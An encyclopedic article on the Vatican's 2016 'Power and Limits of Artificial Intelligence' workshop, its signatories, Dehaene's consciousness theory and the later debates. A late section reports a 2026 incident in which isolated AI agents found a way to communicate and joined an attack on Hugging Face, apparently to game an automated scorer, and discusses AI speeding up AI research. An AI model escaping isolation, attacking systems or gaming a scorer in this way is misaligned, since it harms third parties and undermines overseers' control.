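# The Vatican's 2016 workshop "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence"

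## The meeting, its participants and its published record

"Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence" was a two-day workshop that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy, held in Vatican City on 30 November and 1 December 2016. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. AI researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers met to discuss how far such machines had come, whether they could ever reason or be conscious as people are, and how they would affect work and society. Twenty people signed a short joint text, the Academy's *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) (the "Final Statement"), and a volume of papers, the Proceedings, followed in 2017. The Academy's programme for a later conference, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), lists the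 workshop as "Power and Limitations of Artificial Intelligence".

### The Academy and its interest in AI

The Academy took its present form in 1936, under Pope Pius XI, and traces its origins to a society of scholars founded in Rome in 1603. Members do not have to be religious, as Malay Mail (2024) noted. The president in 2016 was Werner Arber, a Swiss Protestant and microbiologist who had shared the 1978 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on enzymes that cut DNA. Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist and a professed atheist, was a member. Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, an Argentine bishop, had been chancellor since 1998. He ran the Academy from its headquarters, the Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican gardens where the workshop took place.

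AI was not Arber's field. He told Catholic News Agency, whose report Angelus News (2016) carried in full, that the Academy needed a voice in the discussion because its task was "to follow all actual developments in the field of natural sciences". He also worried that machines might take over work that people had always done, and thought it would be bad if they pushed human thinking and problem-solving too far aside.

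The Academy came to artificial intelligence through its earlier work on the brain. Battro and Dehaene (2017), in the Proceedings, *Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, presented the workshop as the next in a series, after meetings in 2003, in 2011 on education and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to change with learning), and in 2012 on neuroscience and the human person. The 2012 meeting ran from 8 to 10 November, according to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Neurociencias y Persona humana* (2014), a Spanish translation of its conclusions. The 2012 group expected, in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Statement of the Working Group on Neurosciences and the Human Person*, that new interfaces would soon link brains to computers and robots, and that these would relieve paralysis but raise hard ethical questions. The programme of the 2016 workshop included brain-computer interfaces.

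The Final Statement names the Academy as host of the 2016 meeting, and its signatories call themselves "this committee", but neither they nor the reporters who covered the event name an organiser. Antonio Battro, of Argentina's National Academy of Education, and Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France in Paris, are confirmed only as editors of the Proceedings. They had also edited the 2012 volume with Wolf Singer, a German brain researcher. All three signed the conclusions of both meetings, as did Sánchez Sorondo and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke. A reasonable guess is that someone in this group planned the workshop.

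### The AI of 2016 and the programme

Most of the AI discussed in 2016 was machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes every step the computer takes. Fleuret (2022), in *Reality, Truth, and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with modern AI, which automatically tunes a program until it works well on known examples. For instance, a straight line that predicts blood pressure from age can be tuned by shifting and tilting it until it runs as close as possible to the measurements. The line has two adjustable numbers, while the systems making news had millions. Most of those systems were artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections of adjustable strength. The physicist Mézard (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits*, described a decade of spectacular breakthroughs and then asked whether one should speak of "intelligence" at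 all.

AlphaGo, the best-known AI system of that year, helps explain Mézard's doubt. The program, made by the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go in March 2016, after learning from thousands of games and then from thousands more against itself. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the same software could not have mastered chess, though the general approach probably could. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted to get past this narrowness. His talk on the first day of the workshop was titled "Towards Artificial General Intelligence", a term for AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

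The Proceedings have two parts. The first is headed "State of the art in artificial intelligence, robotics, brain modeling, brain-computer interfaces". The second is headed "Putative prerogatives of the human brain", followed by a list of candidates, including education, reasoning, creativity, consciousness, the sense of self and ethics, and the question of whether machines could capture them. The two parts probably match the two days of the workshop. Dehaene, whose chapter on consciousness is in the second part, spoke on the second day, and Hassabis's subject on the first day fits the first heading.

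### Who took part

The list under the Final Statement has 21 entries, but Elizabeth Spelke's name appears twice, so there are 20 signatories.

| Field | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI and computer science | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Yann LeCun (Facebook and New York University), Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon University) |
| Neuroscience | Olaf Blanke (EPFL, Lausanne), Stanislas Dehaene (Collège de France), John Donoghue (Brown University), Alexandre Pouget (University of Geneva), Mariano Sigman (Universidad Torcuato Di Tella), Wolf Singer (Max Planck Institute for Brain Research) |
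| Psychology and cognitive science | Laura Schulz (MIT), Elizabeth Spelke (Harvard University), Josh Tenenbaum (MIT) |
| Philosophy | Patricia Churchland (University of California, San Diego), Laurie Ann Paul (University of North Carolina) |
| Mathematics and physics | Stephen Hawking (University of Cambridge), Cédric Villani (Institut Henri Poincaré, Paris) |
| Education | Antonio Battro (National Academy of Education, Argentina), Pierre Léna (La main à la pâte, a French foundation for science teaching) |
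| Officers of the Academy | Werner Arber (president), Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo (chancellor) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Tenenbaum builds computer models of human thought and could also be placed in the first row, and Léna is an astrophysicist by training. However one sorts them, people who study the brain or the mind outnumber people who build AI by about three to one. The list includes no economist, lawyer or specialist in military affairs, so the signatories wrote as well-informed outsiders when they made judgements about jobs, incomes and an arms race, though several were among the world's leading experts on brains and learning machines.

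Villani, one of the signatories, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2010. He entered the French parliament in 2017 and led an initiative on French and European AI strategy, according to a short biography from Mexico's national university (UNAM, 2021).

Some people who did not sign also had a part in the event. Dominique Lambert, of the University of Namur in Belgium, appears in a broadcast about it, and Magela Fuzatti co-wrote a chapter of the Proceedings.

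A signature on the Final Statement does not prove attendance, and it is unclear whether Hawking, who signed it, was at the workshop. He was in Rome the week before for the plenary session, the meeting of the Academy's whole membership. Rome Reports' *Stephen Hawking speaks on the origin of the universe at the Vatican* (2016), dated 25 November, includes footage of his talk there on cosmology, but Vatican Radio's *Stephen Hawking present for audience with Pope Francis* (2016) dates the talk to Saturday 26 November. He met the Pope on Monday 28 November. The workshop opened that Wednesday, and no known report confirms that he attended on either day. Catholic News Agency described Hassabis, Dehaene and LeCun as present, but listed him only "among the scheduled speakers", under the name "Hawkins". The Proceedings include a comment by him, but he could have contributed it and signed the Final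 Statement from Cambridge. He may also well have stayed in Rome for the two extra days.

### The Proceedings and the Pope's address

The Proceedings were published in 2017 as number 132 of Scripta Varia, the Academy's series of conference volumes. The book has 118 pages and opens with a preface, the programme and a list of participants. Villani's chapter is the first and longest in the first part, with about eighteen pages on the achievements and open questions of AI as a mathematician sees them. Singer's chapter on the cerebral cortex as a breakthrough of evolution comes next, followed by Hawking's one-page comment on the ethics of AI. Pouget wrote on the best strategies for making decisions and how the brain carries them out, Churchland on why motivations and drives are "computationally messy", and Battro and Fuzatti on children and robots. The second part begins with Blanke's "Ghost in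 the Machine" and Dehaene's "What Is Consciousness, and Could Machines Have It?"

The first part, which was meant to cover the state of the art, oddly has no chapter by Hassabis, LeCun or Veloso, the three signatories who worked on AI professionally, or by Donoghue, whose field is brain-computer interfaces. A mathematician and several researchers who study the brain describe the technology instead. The interviews that Hassabis, LeCun and Donoghue gave in Rome are therefore more valuable than press interviews usually are.

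According to a notice at the front of the Proceedings, the contributors spoke "with absolute freedom", and their papers represent their own views, not the Academy's. What Churchland or Dehaene wrote is therefore not evidence of what the Academy thought about machine minds, still less of Catholic teaching. The Final Statement is slightly different because the Academy's president and chancellor signed it, but they are listed alphabetically with the other signatories, and the text is an agreement among participants.

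The book also prints, on its cover and again inside, a passage from Pope Francis's speech of 28 November to the plenary session. According to the Holy See Press Office's *To the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2016), that session ran from 25 to 29 November and dealt with science and sustainability. The passage does not mention AI, though a reader could easily take it for the Pope's message to the workshop. In it, he criticises people who treat nature as something to plunder, and he calls for an "ecological conversion" and a search for social justice.

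The full speech, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Session* (Francis, 2016), mentions AI once. Francis listed the subjects before the Academy, from cosmology to food security, ending with "even a passionate seminar on power and the limits of artificial intelligence". The editors of the Proceedings left out that sentence, which comes directly before the passage they printed. Later in the speech, the Pope warned that "new forms of power" from the prevailing economic and technological model could irreversibly harm democracy, justice and freedom as well as the environment. His subject was the ecological crisis, and he gave no view on intelligent machines, though one can read AI into the warning.

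### Press coverage

Most coverage of the workshop goes back to a single article by Elise Harris for Catholic News Agency, so the coverage looks wider than it was. Catholic Online ran the text on 4 December as *That is an extremely important goal that has not been achieved yet* (2016), using a remark of Dehaene's as the headline. Canada's *Catholic Register* published it the next day as *Vatican weighs in on power, limits of artificial intelligence* (Harris, 2016). RealClearReligion's *Vatican Weighs in on Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) linked to the story.

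Harris interviewed Arber, Hassabis, Dehaene and LeCun, and the last three mostly explained their work. Hassabis said that technologies are neutral and that DeepMind had an ethics board. He said Google's current uses of AI included sorting photographs and saving energy in data centres. LeCun described systems that examined about a billion photographs that Facebook's users uploaded each day, partly to describe them to blind people. He expected safer transport and rapid progress in medicine, and he considered fears of a robot takeover a matter for philosophy for the time being. Dehaene's concern was closer to the workshop's second part. He said brain science could now model what happens when a person becomes aware of something, so one could ask whether a computer might become aware too. He also wanted machines to respect moral laws as well as legal ones, the goal in Catholic Online's headline.

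The article overlaps with the Final Statement on jobs, which both Arber and Dehaene brought up, but on little else. Harris did not mention the statement itself, military AI, or the signatories' fear that companies would keep the profits of AI to themselves. The article does cover DeepMind's board and the Partnership on AI, a forum that several large technology companies had just founded. The signatories welcomed such steps by the industry, but they also called for outside civil boards to evaluate the technology, which the article left out.

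Rome Reports, an agency that covers the Vatican, broadcast the television item *Vatican analyzes the difference between humans and robots amidst AI advancements* (2016) on the second day of the workshop. Hassabis told the interviewer that this was his second visit and that he hoped AI would serve human experts as a tool in medicine and science. Donoghue described devices that pick up brain signals and give some movement back to people with strokes or spinal injuries, then wondered about a person who was 20 per cent human and 80 per cent machine. Lambert said that machines cannot make moral decisions and that the "unique place of human beings" needed restoring.

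The narrator went further than any of the three and named the soul, with the moral compass, as the trait that still makes humans human. The Final Statement does not contain the word "soul", or "dignity", which the narrator also used. Its signatories did write of "areas that define us as humans", but they listed abilities such as language, learning from a single example and judging one's own confidence, which AI researchers were already working on and a machine might come to have. The broadcast therefore distinguished people from machines by something the signatories had not discussed in their text.

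The Academy was willing to have scientists discuss the soul, and its 2012 working group debated the subject at length. The philosophers held that the soul gives a living being its unity, while the neuroscientists thought that brain activity could account for autonomous action. The 2012 signatories included a cardinal, Georges Cottier, and Enrico Berti, a scholar of Aristotle. The two philosophers who signed in 2016 were Churchland, well known for treating questions about the mind as questions about the brain, and Paul, who works on choice and experience. The change in participants may be enough to explain the change in vocabulary.

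Secular press coverage of the Academy that week focused on Stephen Hawking. DW's *Pope meets physicist Stephen Hawking* (2016) reported on the papal audience and the Pope's appeal to scientists to protect the environment. The workshop was little remembered, even among people who followed the Vatican. Vatican News (2019) still listed it, along with a March 2018 workshop on AI and democracy, as a forerunner of a later conference on robotics and AI. But America (2021), a Jesuit magazine, described a conference that autumn as the Vatican's second event on AI, counting a February 2020 meeting as the first.

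In March 2024 Pope Francis made Hassabis an ordinary member of the Academy, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Resignations and Appointments* (2024). Aleteia's *Google AI expert named to Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2024) noted that Hassabis had been at the Vatican for the 2016 conference.

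## Whether machines could do what human brains do

Stanislas Dehaene gave the workshop's most detailed answer to this question, in his talk and his chapter of the Proceedings. He thought the machines of 2016 were not conscious, but that brain science was beginning to show what they would need to become conscious. He compared people's brains when they notice something and when they miss it, and described the difference as a kind of information processing. He could then ask whether any machine processed information in that way.

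### Three levels of processing

Dehaene distinguished unconscious processing, conscious access and self-representation. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, *Science*, 2017) labels these three levels C0, C1 and C2.

The brain can process many kinds of information unconsciously (C0). In one experiment, people saw a face for 50 milliseconds, masked by other images so that they did not notice it. They then responded faster to a second, visible face if it belonged to the same person, even when the two pictures showed that person from different angles. Other experiments found that people register the meaning of words they do not see and learn from rewards they are not aware of. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the deep-learning networks of the time mostly did this kind of processing.

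Conscious access (C1) makes information available to the whole person. A driver who notices the fuel light can remember it, mention it to a passenger and decide to stop for petrol. Self-representation (C2) is knowledge of one's own state, such as feeling unsure of an answer or realising a mistake just after making it. Eighteen-month-old infants already have some of this knowledge. When they had to choose which of two boxes held a toy, they asked a parent for help mainly when they were likely to be wrong.

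C1 and C2 can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after errors they have not consciously noticed, which is self-monitoring (C2) without awareness (C1). When people have false memories, something comes to mind (C1), but they lack an accurate sense of how far to trust it (C2).

Dehaene's evidence for the boundary between C0 and C1 comes from brain recordings. An image that a person fails to see still produces brain activity, but it is usually weak and soon fades. If the person sees the image, activity surges across a wide network by about 300 milliseconds, an all-or-nothing change that he calls "ignition". Single cells show a similar pattern. One patient had a neuron that responded to pictures of the World Trade Center. It fired little or not at all when the picture lasted 33 milliseconds, and at 66 milliseconds or longer it fired strongly only when the patient recognised the picture.

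The two cases differ more in how far brain activity spreads and how stable it is than in when it occurs. Timing alone can't distinguish them, because an unseen word that clashes in meaning with its neighbour can affect the brain's language areas 400 milliseconds later.

Dehaene explains these findings with the theory of a global neuronal workspace. The brain has many specialised systems working in parallel, such as those for vision, memory and movement. They often support different actions, but an animal has to settle on one. For example, a thirsty elephant that walks up to 50 kilometres straight to a water hole has to combine memory with what it senses and then stick to its choice. In this theory, a network with limited capacity selects one piece of information at a time, holds it and broadcasts it to the specialised systems. The information is conscious when the network selects it, and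 no further process is needed.

### What machines lacked

Dehaene's chapter lists four features that machines lacked: global sharing of information, a record of their own abilities, knowledge of when they may be wrong, and a model of other minds. He illustrated the first with a smartphone, whose apps do not share information. Suppose a friend texts that their train is an hour late. The calendar still shows the old meeting time and the map still advises leaving now, even though each app may be working as designed. With a shared workspace, the phone could make the delay available to every app at once, including apps that weren't designed to handle train delays.

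The *Science* article uses a car as an example. The car's fuel light comes on, but it drives past petrol stations marked on its own GPS map. A shared workspace would let the navigation system respond to the light. With self-monitoring, the car would also keep a list of its parts and programs, with an estimate of how likely each was to succeed at a given task, and update the list when something failed.

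Engineers already had some of the pieces. Dehaene and colleagues mention "blackboard systems" from the 1960s, in which separate programs posted their results where other programs could use them, and DeepMind's PathNet, which learned what route to take through its many small networks for each task. Researchers had also trained one network to predict how well another would perform. For calculating confidence, the article cites work on neural circuits co-written by Alexandre Pouget, who also signed the Final Statement. Part of the remaining work in 2017 was therefore to combine existing pieces. The article covers other minds in only half a sentence, and has more on reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceives from what one has imagined.

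### The objection from subjective experience

Carter and six colleagues replied in *Science* in January 2018 that the article had asked the wrong question. To find out whether a machine is conscious, they wrote, we have to ask whether it experiences colours, smells or emotions, which the article had left to its last paragraph as a philosophical matter. They thought a system could have global sharing and self-monitoring without experience, or experience without either. They also doubted that consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where Dehaene places much of the workspace.

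Their most awkward point for Dehaene was that many AI systems already broadcast a winning result internally and estimate their own confidence. If such processes were strong signs of consciousness, some machines would already be conscious, which the article had denied.

Dehaene and colleagues answered that the two ingredients had to be present together and correctly implemented. They accused their critics of assuming their conclusion, since experience may simply be information that the brain shares widely and checks for reliability. Their best evidence is blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to objects there while believing they are guessing. They have lost the ability to report what they see (C1) and to judge how well they are doing (C2), and they say the experience is gone too.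 Dehaene and colleagues added that a critic who demands more proof than this from a machine could equally doubt that other people are conscious.

The reply makes a stronger claim than the article. In October the three had denied that current networks were on the verge of consciousness, and in January they wrote that conscious states were "on the verge of becoming implementable in machines". The statements are compatible, since the first is about existing networks and the second is about what engineers could build. But blindsight shows only that experience and the two functions disappear together in people, not that building the functions would produce the experience.

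### Language models and the two criteria

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, came after this exchange. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) proposed assessing AI much as Dehaene had, by listing features from each leading theory and checking systems for them. Workspace theory requires specialised modules that compete for a narrow workspace, which then broadcasts the winning module's information to the others. A plain language model meets the broadcast requirement reasonably well, because later layers can use the output of earlier ones. It meets the competition requirement less well, because little in its design forces information through a bottleneck.

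Agents, which combine a language model with separate memory stores and tools, look closer to a workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argued in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that if workspace theory is true, such agents might easily be made conscious, if they are not already.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, provides experimental evidence on self-monitoring. Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity for a particular concept, added it to a model while it was running, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In a further test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer. The model normally said the word was an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey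 had also added the matching concept to its earlier activity. This is close to reality monitoring, but it is unreliable, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

Machines have therefore acquired some of what Dehaene said consciousness requires. Someone who accepts his theory should take the possibility of machine consciousness more seriously than in 2016. Someone who agrees with Carter would conclude from the same results only that machines have become more capable.

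### Drives, bodies and moral decisions

Other participants worked on subjects that Dehaene's two criteria mostly leave out. Patricia Churchland's chapter is on motivations and drives. Its title does not give her argument, but she wrote about the subject elsewhere. In *2016 AAAS Induction* (Churchland, 2020), her remarks for her induction into the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she discussed where moral values come from and described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as "a kind of soft-tissue computer" that sits on top of much older structures for motivation, drives and emotions. Later, in *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (Churchland, 2019), she said that she did not know what reasoning is, but that, contrary to what people long supposed, it cannot be entirely separate from emotion.

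If that is right, a machine that copied only the "computer" would lack part of what makes human thought work. But Churchland has not ruled out thinking machines. *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which she wrote with her husband Paul, was a response to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. The Churchlands thought that classical AI, which works by such rules, was unlikely to produce conscious machines, but that systems modelled on the brain might.

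Engineers can imitate drives to some extent. Researchers have given a simulated robot a model of the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hunger, and the robot explores when "satiated" and heads for food when "hungry". IAI's *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, an essay by the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri, goes further and argues that machines need motivation to act sensibly and can have it without feeling driven. Carter's objection applies here too, since hunger without the feeling may not be hunger.

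Wolf Singer's view of machines is also unclear from the title of his chapter on the cerebral cortex. In a research summary from about a year later, *Information processing in the cerebral cortex*, Singer (2018) wrote that artificial systems already outperformed biological ones in many domains, but that the cortex used some computational strategies that differed substantially from theirs. One known difference is in learning. A connection between brain cells keeps a chemical trace of recent activity for a while, and the connection changes lastingly only if a signal that the outcome was good arrives before the trace fades. Singer expected that understanding the cortex would help engineers design much more efficient machines, so he evidently did not think its methods were impossible to copy.

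Jean-Pierre Changeux, who helped Dehaene develop the workspace model in the 1990s, has since put more weight on biology. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) compared AI with the evolution of the human brain. They found AI limited in its ability to reproduce human consciousness, but did not rule out a partial or different kind. One can therefore accept the workspace model of human consciousness and still doubt that a workspace would be enough to make a machine conscious.

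Olaf Blanke's subject was the self. His chapter's title gives little detail, but in the abstract of another talk, *Neuroscience of self-consciousness*, he described the ordinary experience of a "real me" that lives in "my" body and has all of one's thoughts. Experimenters can disturb this experience. *Neurological and Robot-Controlled Induction of an Apparition*, a study that Blanke led, examined patients with brain damage who felt that someone was standing near them when nobody was. The researchers then used a robot to repeat healthy people's hand movements as touches on their backs. When the touches came after a short delay, some participants felt a stranger behind them.

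The experiment suggests that the sense of being one person in one place depends on the brain matching movement with touch. A robot, unlike a chatbot, has a body with which it could do this matching. The roboticist Tony Prescott, who creates machines with capacities such as memory, emotion and a sense of self, spoke at the Royal Society's *From being to identity* (2025), a meeting on analysing and building the self. A body may therefore be necessary for a human kind of self and still be possible for a machine.

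Dominique Lambert took a firmer position, telling Rome Reports that machines cannot make moral decisions. He gave no reason in the short interview. He might have meant that a machine is unable to weigh right and wrong, or that its output does not count as a decision because nobody is answerable for it. Better machines could prove the first claim wrong but would have no bearing on the second. Dehaene disagreed with at least the first, since he told Harris that he had no problem with a machine making ethical judgements similar to a person's.

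### General intelligence and the missing memory

Demis Hassabis took an engineer's approach in his talk on artificial general intelligence, which dealt with what machines could do, not what they might experience. The Catholic Register described his work as "making machines smarter" by building systems that learn for themselves. Rome Reports said that, according to scientists, the main ability machines still lacked was recalling past events and using them to plan ahead. Hassabis knew this problem from his earlier career in neuroscience. In 2007, he and colleagues had reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, also struggled to imagine new scenes.

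The gap has since narrowed a great deal. AI agents now keep notes on their work, consult them, and carry out programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Pouget was more cautious about the science of decisions, the subject of his chapter. In *The Agony of Choice*, a talk the following May, Pouget (2017) explained how neural circuits could carry out the best possible policy for simple choices between options of different value. He then said that such models were too limited for complex decisions. Researchers largely went on to build machines that handle complex decisions without waiting for a theory of how brains make them.

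The Final Statement, from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, lists eight human abilities on which major research was under way: language, symbol processing, learning from one example, self-evaluation, judging confidence, working out a program from examples, conceiving goals, and combining existing modules in one general-purpose system. Three of these resemble Dehaene's criteria for consciousness, and he may well have suggested them. Self-evaluation and judging confidence belong to C2, and combining modules is close to a workspace. The list omits consciousness itself, emotion and the body, perhaps because the signatories could agree more easily about functions than about experience. Language models now do much of what the list describes, though people still set most of their goals.

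### What evidence could decide it

Dehaene and his critics ultimately disagree about whether a mind is a set of functions. If it is, anything that performs those functions has a mind, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Christof Koch, who signed Carter's letter, favours integrated information theory, which contradicts this view. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on the program it runs. In his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch concludes that an ordinary computer could in principle simulate human behaviour without experiencing anything. A human level of consciousness would require hardware built more like a brain.

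No conversation with a machine could settle this, because both theories allow for a computer that talks exactly like a person. Researchers can instead test the theories on human brains, as the Cogitate Consortium (2025) did in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of each theory agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, which they did not find either. The results weaken both theories' detailed claims about the brain but do not show whether functions are enough.

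These experiments also depend on people reporting what they experienced, and reporting requires the access that Dehaene identifies with consciousness. Ned Block, another signatory of the letter, has long argued that people experience more than they can access. If he is right, the experience they can't access would be hard to detect by asking them.

John Donoghue raised part-machine people as an ethical problem, and told Rome Reports that the discussion should take place before the technology exists. Such people could also provide a different test, because someone who received an artificial replacement for part of the brain could compare life before and after. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" along these lines. If a patient with a well-made implant reported that some part of experience had vanished, that would be evidence against chips as a basis for consciousness.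 A report that nothing had changed would be harder to interpret, because a patient whose implant copied the function perfectly would give the same report whether or not experience had changed.

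## The benefits and dangers the participants saw

The participants disagreed about machine minds, but they agreed on a short account of how AI might help and harm people. Its judgements cover both the world of 2016 and the future.

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway intelligence | No evidence that one was about to emerge | Description of 2016 |
| State of the field | AI was far from human and had no overarching mathematical framework | Description of 2016 |
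| Jobs | Computerised devices were replacing millions of jobs, which widened gaps in income and knowledge | Description of 2016 |
| Economy and society | AI would soon raise important concerns unless channelled for public benefit | Conditional forecast |
| Profits | Companies might keep the revenues of AI | Possibility |
| Military | There might be a new and costly arms race | Possibility |
| Children | Nobody knew how intelligent assistants affect the developing brain | Description of 2016 |
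| Motivation | People might lose it where AI is superior | Possibility |
| Science, medicine, education, energy | AI might bring large advances | Possibility |

Most of the sentences about the future contain the word "may", so later events can bear them out but can hardly refute them.

### Why Hawking and LeCun could both sign

Those who signed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences text wrote that "no evidence suggests the imminent emergence" of a runaway intelligence, an AI that escapes human direction and has "a will of its own". LeCun, one of the signatories, also thought the technology was nowhere near powerful enough for a robot takeover, according to Angelus News.

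Hawking, one of the signatories, had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Pope Francis quoted this warning in a speech published by the Vatican (2024). Hawking feared that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

Hawking was still worried on 19 October 2016, six weeks before the workshop, when he spoke in Cambridge at the opening of a research centre on the future of intelligence. The University of Cambridge published the full speech in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Hawking saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he thought computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He hoped AI would help end disease and poverty, but feared autonomous weapons, economic disruption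 and new ways for a few people to oppress the many. He also said AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. The same phrase appears in the Final Statement and may have come from him, though it is a common idiom.

Hawking was talking about what could happen one day, whereas the Final Statement is about the evidence in 2016 and what was imminent. Someone who thought AI may eventually threaten humanity could still agree that there was no sign of it yet, as could someone who doubted it ever would. Hawking and LeCun could therefore both sign without settling how much attention the distant danger deserved. Hawking called research on the risks crucial to the future of the species, while LeCun put the safety and reliability of existing systems first.

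### AI research and agents in 2026

The sentence about runaway intelligence was accurate for 2016. It is less clearly accurate today, partly because AI now helps to build AI, which is a step towards the process Hawking feared.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

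Doubling the pace of research is far from having a machine that redesigns itself. People still direct the research, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

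Evidence about what is imminent has also become harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

AI agents have also acted outside their limits. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents took part even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

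These agents did escape human direction for a few days. It is more doubtful that they had a will of their own, because they mainly seem to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer worked to get a passing score. The Final Statement describes this problem better in its recommendations, where the signatories warned that an AI's value function, the measure of success it is built to maximise, could have "inhuman consequences". Their list of dangers does not mention hacking.

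### What LeCun and Hassabis say now

LeCun, who has left Facebook's parent company Meta and founded AMI Labs, is as calm as he was in Rome. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the badly designed enclosures meant to hold them. He is right that the agents were pursuing the score they had been given. But nobody asked them to attack another company, and poor containment doesn't explain why they did so once they could.

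He argued this more fully in Seoul in October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said an AI takeover is science fiction because current systems are not smart enough to control humanity and progress comes gradually across many fields. He also said that AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, since it is central to both hacking and AI research.

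Hassabis is more worried than LeCun. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that at a summit in Dublin in October, he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. He agrees with LeCun that today's systems are too weak to cause major damage, but he expects that to change. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he has also asked for urgent action in what he called the "precious window before AGI arrives". LeCun would probably still endorse the 2016 sentence, but Hassabis might want to qualify it.

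Hassabis does not think artificial general intelligence has arrived. In early 2026, he said in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that consistency and true creativity were still missing. He described true creativity as posing a deep new question, not only solving a hard one. He also said that nobody knew whether larger versions of current models would be enough. A mathematical framework of the kind the signatories found lacking might let researchers work that out without building the models first, as they must now.

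### Science, medicine and energy

In Rome, Hassabis hoped that AI would be a tool for experts, and the best example since then is AlphaFold, a system from his own company, DeepMind, that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could in principle fold in about 10<sup>300</sup> ways, too many to check one by one. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which researchers can look up for free. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

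The signatories expected AI to advance "every area of science and society", but AlphaFold is weaker evidence for that. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding has all three. AI has also made great progress recently in mathematics, which has a clear measure of success because a proof is either valid or not. Many social problems have no such measure, and people disagree about what would count as solving them.

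LeCun said in 2016 that prototypes had already proved better than human radiologists at picking out tumours. A Swedish trial has since tested whether AI helps radiologists find breast cancer, and Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening by radiologists with help from AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

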